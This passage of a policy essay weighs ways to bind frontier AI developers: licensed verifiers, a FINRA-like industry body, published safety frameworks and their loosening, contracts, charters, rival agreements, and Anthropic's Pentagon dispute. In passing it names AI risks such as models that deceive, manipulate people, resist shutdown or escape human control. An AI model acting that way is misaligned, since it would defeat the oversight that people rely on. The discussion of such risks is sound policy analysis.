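The verifiers' finances add to the problem. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from each of five clients. A strict report would lose it one client, while a lenient report would keep the client but risk the verifier's license and with it all $50 million. Leniency is more profitable on average if the chance of losing the license is below 20%. For a verifier with only one client, leniency is more profitable unless losing the license is certain. Only a handful of developers would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. If many verifiers competed for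 them, most would have one client or none, so more competition would make the verifiers less independent.

Defenders reply that government would hold verifiers to one public standard. Fathom says officials could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved unreliable in practice. King adds that verifiers would compete on reputation, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or more expensive. But a verifier could be quick, competent and inexpensive and still be lenient with developers.

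Weil answers that officials who could reliably spot a lenient verifier would know enough to inspect developers themselves, which removes much of the reason for using verifiers. He would give the job to insurers instead. His argument is slightly overstated, because checking a sample of the verifiers' work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. Officials can also stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier by assigning verifiers at random, which requires no knowledge of AI.

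An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested ways to make private pollution audits more reliable. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the results can't be credited to random assignment alone. Rechecking a factory's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about whether an AI model might escape human control.

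Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't depend on any one developer for money. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to many new bonds. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which studied the idea but never adopted it. If Congress wants verifiers assigned by lottery, it should require the lottery in the statute rather than leave the choice to an agency.

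### One industry body under a supervisor

If there is only one standards body, a developer can't choose a more lenient one. The usual model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body whose rules bind its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms have to join FINRA and fund it.

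Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on July 14, 2026. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Most of the board's members would be independent, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

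People who rarely agree about AI praised the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted that starting with voluntary tests was pragmatic but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for a body that would answer to the SEC (republished in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but in late August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had made no further progress. By December, the three main AI bills in Congress all relied on the Commerce Department,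 so the idea of an industry body had lost much of its momentum.

An executive order could only have started the process. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that broke the agreement's standards. This would require no new law, but a later president could end it as easily as Trump ended Biden's executive order.

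#### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In 2021 FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". Kahn reports that a consulting firm that advises on lawsuits against brokers found at least 13 that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. The consulting firm's business gives it a reason to look for faults, and none of this proves that a government agency would have been stricter. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) would give bodies like FINRA only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

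#### A board the president can't fire

In Thomas's design, independence comes from the board rather than the supervising agency. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto candidates but not choose them.

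The double vote is meant to produce governors whom both sides respect, but it also lets industry block any independent candidate it dislikes. On a board with ten industry governors, as FINRA has, five could block a candidate by withholding their votes. Over several rounds of appointments, the independent governors might increasingly be people the developers are comfortable with. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related worry they call "composition drift".

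Funding is a smaller problem in this design because Thomas would pay for the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power. The statute would set the charge's minimum and maximum as shares of computing spending. Neither developers nor a congressional committee that disliked the body's decisions could cut off its funding.

Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected. That seems right for routine rules that cost some companies more than others, but is less convincing for a scandal that could bring tougher regulation on the whole industry, like the lawsuit that nuclear operators wanted settled after Three Mile Island.

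#### Why officials have to approve private rules

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to a private group that no official controls. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Congress then passed a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a federal commission, and the Court upheld it in 1940.

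An AI industry body's rules would therefore need approval from its supervising agency, and some courts also want the agency to be able to rewrite them. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to write safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2022 because the supervising agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, although two other appeals courts had upheld the scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

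The doctrine also limits how quickly a private body can act. Another appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI safety body might similarly have to wait for review by its government supervisor before shutting a developer out of the market.

Giving an agency more power to rewrite the rules of Thomas's board therefore makes courts more likely to accept those rules, but it also makes the board's independence matter less. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to listed subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. Those limits would make it harder for the agency to override the board, but a court might decide that they leave the agency with too little control.

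The board members' job security could also fail in court. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is formally a private nonprofit, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down its members' protection from dismissal. The SEC appoints those members, whereas Thomas's board would choose its own. But he suggests that the first independent governors be named in the statute or chosen by a committee that includes the supervisor. The larger the government's part in choosing them, the more his board would resemble the accounting board.

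### What happens under a bad supervisor

**A hostile supervisor** might want weaker rules, or might want to punish one company. Consensus standards would be affected least, because customers and juries can use them whether or not officials approve. A hostile official could damage verifiers more. Under the FRONTIER Act, one ground for revoking a license is that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. In such a fast-changing field, an official could say that about almost any strict verifier. An industry body would keep its existing rules and examiners unless the supervisor could repeal those rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. But the supervisor could reject every new rule and veto every new governor.

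The administration has already interfered with the most likely supervisor, CAISI, the government's AI testing center. According to Kahn, it replaced its first choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months.

**An idle supervisor** would keep the verifier system from starting. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill created the office in a single line of its definitions. The bill included no budget and no special power to hire experts, while the earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. Without licensing rules there would be no IVOs, and developers couldn't be blamed for not hiring one. If the supervisor went idle later, IVOs could keep working,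 but nobody would punish the lenient ones.

If the agency supervising an industry body stopped acting, the body would be stuck with its old rules, which might be useless after two generations of models. Securities law partly solves this problem by treating a rule proposed by FINRA as approved if the SEC misses its deadline for deciding on it. An AI statute could do the same for new safety rules. A developer would probably challenge a rule approved this way under the nondelegation doctrine, since no official would have decided to approve it.

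A private body adds little protection if the developers it supervises have influence over it, as they would over a verifier they had hired or a standards committee full of their employees. Thomas's board might resist that influence for some years because its independent governors would keep their seats, but industry could veto their replacements.

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Even if the Commerce Department were captured, a state attorney general who had opted in could still read a developer's incident reports and take it to court.

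## Can AI companies bind themselves by contract and corporate charter?

A developer can promise to be careful without waiting for a regulator, a licensed verifier or an industry body. But a promise to hold back dangerous models is easy to keep until the company has one that would make a lot of money. Whether the company keeps the promise then depends on who can enforce it and how easily the company can change it.

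| Form of the promise | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Usually nobody | Publish another post |
| Published safety framework | California's attorney general, if state law covers the framework | Publish a weaker framework |
| Contract with an outside party | The other party | Agree on an amendment, or pay damages |
| Charter provision | Shareholders, or trustees with special voting rights | Win the votes needed to amend the charter |
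| Undertaking to a state official | That official and any successor | Persuade the official to release it |

The commitments in the lower rows are usually stronger, but a contract with a customer determined to enforce it can be stronger than a charter provision enforceable only by shareholders who have little reason to object.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. Outsiders had no contract to enforce, because they had given OpenAI nothing in return for the promise. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public claim as deceptive, as it has done with privacy policies, but the president can now dismiss its commissioners at will.

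### What happened to the safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards ready whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, or else to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

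The February 2026 rewrite loosened that commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations:

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
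2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has made no promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when a binding promise would matter most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it makes that judgment itself.

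Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for biological risk but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. The think tank RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

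The third reason explains why Anthropic couldn't promise the safeguards, but not why it dropped the promise to pause. A company can always stop training, and the old policy was written for the case in which safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise because of competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

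That could be true, but it depends on how much rivals would slow down if Anthropic did. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If it does, a pause by the leading company would ease some of the pressure on the others and harm safety less than the policy suggests.

Some outsiders had believed the old policy was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. In Anthropic's defense, the written policy was less binding than employees had reportedly described. It had always allowed the board to amend it, and the 2024 version already said that the company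 might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

Smaller revisions show how a company behaves when it writes, interprets and enforces its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. On May 14, 2025, eight days before first putting its next security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason each time, but an outside enforcer might have asked for better evidence before agreeing.

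Anthropic credits the policy with pushing staff to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons. The new version requires a public report on risk every three to six months. It replaces some firm requirements with public but nonbinding goals, and the company has met at least some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Meeting that goal had no commercial cost beyond the engineers' time, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would meet a goal that required it to withhold a product.

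OpenAI and Google DeepMind added similar exceptions before Anthropic's rewrite:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards aren't ready | 2026: promise to delay only if rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards | 2025: may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
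| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold back a model, or add further checks, if it might reach a dangerous level before safeguards are ready | 2025: adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's conditions for using its exception require it to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind also broadened its framework in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. The frameworks now describe the risks in more detail, but the companies' promises to stop have become more conditional.

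Wallsten cites two outside assessments of voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute graded seven leading companies in 2025. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for planning against existential risks. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its grades reflect a demanding view of what companies should do. A separate study found that companies varied widely in how well they kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

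### How California can penalize a broken framework

Voluntary frameworks also gave legislators something to copy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own published framework if the developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false statement about compliance, unless the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

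The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the limit applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims could still sue for their own injuries.

Suppose a developer's framework requires another month of testing, and waiting would cost it $100 million in sales. The penalty for breaking the framework would be at most $1 million if a court counted one violation. The developer could avoid even that by weakening the framework first, which SB 53 allows as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state enforces the company's current promises but doesn't stop it from promising less later. A developer that expects strict enforcement also has a reason to write a vague framework.

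In an early dispute over vague wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording had been ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if such a model could also act autonomously for long periods. A court would have to decide what the company had meant by that wording.

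Developers can also choose which of their documents is legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. California could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework under the statute. Unless that argument succeeded, breaking the voluntary policy, which is the better known of the two, would not in itself lead to a penalty, though lying about it still could.

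### Why a contract needs somebody who wants to enforce it

The other party to a contract can sue without asking any official to act first, which makes a contract look stronger. But a court will enforce it only if someone with a right under it sues, and that person may prefer not to.

Suppose a developer promises a testing organization 30 days with each new model before release, and then releases one after 10. The testers could sue, but they may not want to risk losing access to the next model. They also have little to win, because damages normally compensate a party for its own loss, and the testers have lost only 20 days of work. The people whom the missing tests might have protected usually can't sue unless the contract was meant to give them rights.

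The parties could agree on a payment of $1 billion for each breach, but American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. Lawyers can sometimes avoid this problem by making the payment a fee for an option the contract allows, such as releasing early. A court could also order the developer to delay the release if the testers asked beforehand and the judge was willing to act within days.

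The parties to a contract can amend it whenever they both agree, even if it is fully enforceable. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to restrict Microsoft's rights once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI had presented this as protection for its mission. In October 2025 the two companies changed the terms, and no member of the public had a contractual right to object. Under the new terms, an expert panel would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel agreed.

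A safety contract would be harder to undo if it gave separate rights to several parties with different interests, such as an insurer, a testing nonprofit and a large customer, because the developer would need all of them to agree to an amendment. The developer could also promise each of them to wait six months before any weakening took effect, a delay that would usually outlast the temptation to rush out a particular model. Anthropic, by contrast, can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect.

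### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the leading developers began letting outsiders observe their work from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the team of six workspace and equipment.

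According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information. METR can disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and say whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organizations would publish independently, although OpenAI could redact confidential information and request delays.

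The first results from Anthropic show how much those terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Readers therefore must trust METR's judgment on the most important points, though they know what kind of evidence is missing.

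METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that one part of a report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A company that expects such reviews has a reason to argue more carefully.

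But the evaluators can't stop a release. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the precautions are good enough. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trustees who elect some of its directors ask for one, though that review can be private. Otherwise, it needs one only if it both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information from the public report that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The disagreement over the early warning threshold suggests that the company and its reviewers may not agree about when a model has crossed the automated research threshold.

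Evaluators' financial ties are another weak point. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic is paying its own evaluator, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt that work.

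Amodei describes the access as a voluntary commitment, so the company could decide not to renew it. The embarrassment of not renewing would be a real deterrent, especially just after a critical report, when outsiders would most easily guess the reason.

### Trusts, charters and attorneys general

A corporate charter can give power to people who don't profit from the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold special shares that let them elect some of the directors, and the number they can elect rises over time to a majority of the board.

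The safety policy gives the trust some direct powers. The trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the choice of reviewers. They must also approve the report itself if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. This check is sensible because every company in a race can make that argument. However, the board only has to consult the trustees before amending the policy, so it could remove the check without their approval. The trustees have a stronger power, which is to replace directors, but that takes longer than amending the policy.

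A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the arrangement. The company explained this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it means the trust is secure only while enough shareholders accept it or can't organize against it.

A board with formal control of a company may still be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but directors who wanted to block a valuable model could face the same threat from employees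 who own shares.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. A listing would bring in investors who didn't choose the company for its mission, but it would also create more shareholders who could try to enforce that mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how it balances profit and purpose if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. They would rarely win, because courts defer to informed decisions by directors with no conflict of interest. Investors could also sue over misleading statements about safety if they lost money.

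Shareholders have occasionally obtained money by suing over a neglected safety duty. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, investors sued the directors for failing to monitor airplane safety. A Delaware judge let the case continue in 2021, and it settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. But this suit came after the crashes, and a lawsuit might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

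#### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring put some of its promises in the hands of state officials. The company had been a nonprofit with a profit-making subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and it wanted to remove the cap to raise more money. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to oppose the plan. Both agreed in October 2025 after negotiating conditions:

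- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation, although it owned only about 26% of the shares at the time.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can require precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
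- The chair of the safety committee can't be a director of the corporation.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These commitments are stronger than a safety framework because OpenAI can't drop them by publishing a new version. They also don't depend on the president. A federal law preempting state rules on AI development would probably not affect them, since the states' authority comes from general charity and corporate law.

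The states' conditions still leave most decisions to OpenAI's own people. The company's two boards could share nearly all their members, and an attorney general can more easily notice that the company has abolished its safety committee than that the committee has become too lenient. The states also had unusual leverage in 2025 because OpenAI needed them to approve a deal. A future attorney general asked to relax a condition would be dealing with a large employer and taxpayer, and would have no comparable deal to approve. Anthropic and Google were never charities, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to demand such terms from them.

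### Agreements among rivals to slow down

Any developer can withhold a model on its own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to pause, and it can resume releases without permission too. A pause on general release also doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

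Developers say they can't slow down alone, but a contract among all of them to slow down could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers agreed to release nothing for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges in serious cases, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

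A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it rested on the idea that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

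When rivals share research or agree on a technical standard, courts are more tolerant because they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to run the same test for biological weapons would therefore be much safer legally than an agreement to stop training. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them, which is how Amodei wants to solve the problem.

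There are good reasons not to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law entirely. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers could use a safety pact to avoid expensive precautions or to keep out a new competitor.

The Justice Department can give companies some antitrust protection by reviewing a proposed agreement and stating in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. But the letter doesn't bind a later administration or stop customers and state attorneys general from suing. A statute would give stronger protection, as would a voluntary agreement that the president sponsors under the Defense Production Act. Rivals that want to slow down together therefore need the government's permission, even if the government doesn't have to enforce the agreement.

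Officials can also use antitrust law against companies for being more careful than the president wants. In July 2019, while the Trump administration was weakening federal limits on car emissions, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter ones. The Justice Department soon opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies. It dropped the matter the following February without charging anyone, but by then other carmakers had seen that joining the agreement could get them investigated.

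Anthropic's policy contains a way around the problem. The company says publicly that it will match competitors' precautions if they can all show that theirs are strong. Each rival could adopt the same rule without any agreement between them. This is lawful as long as the companies really do decide independently, although a detailed public offer to stop if others stop could look like an invitation to collude. The approach is also slow, because each company needs convincing evidence about what the others are doing in private.

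### The Pentagon's fight over contract terms

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to relax contract terms that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The administration also told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the order left the military free to choose another supplier. But the government could not use the dispute to order every agency to cut ties with Anthropic,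 or to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

The second case was narrower and concerned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1, so the military and its contractors could not use Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

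No court ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so in that sense its private terms survived. But the company had to give up the Pentagon as a customer to keep them, and a developer that depended more on military sales might have given in. Anthropic also lost influence over how the Pentagon uses AI, since the military could buy from a rival with looser terms.

The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for developers that want to bind themselves more tightly. The court counted the restrictions built into Claude as part of the security risk, because they had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. If Anthropic had put the same limits in its charter, where its executives could not waive them, the Pentagon could have argued that the risk was even greater.
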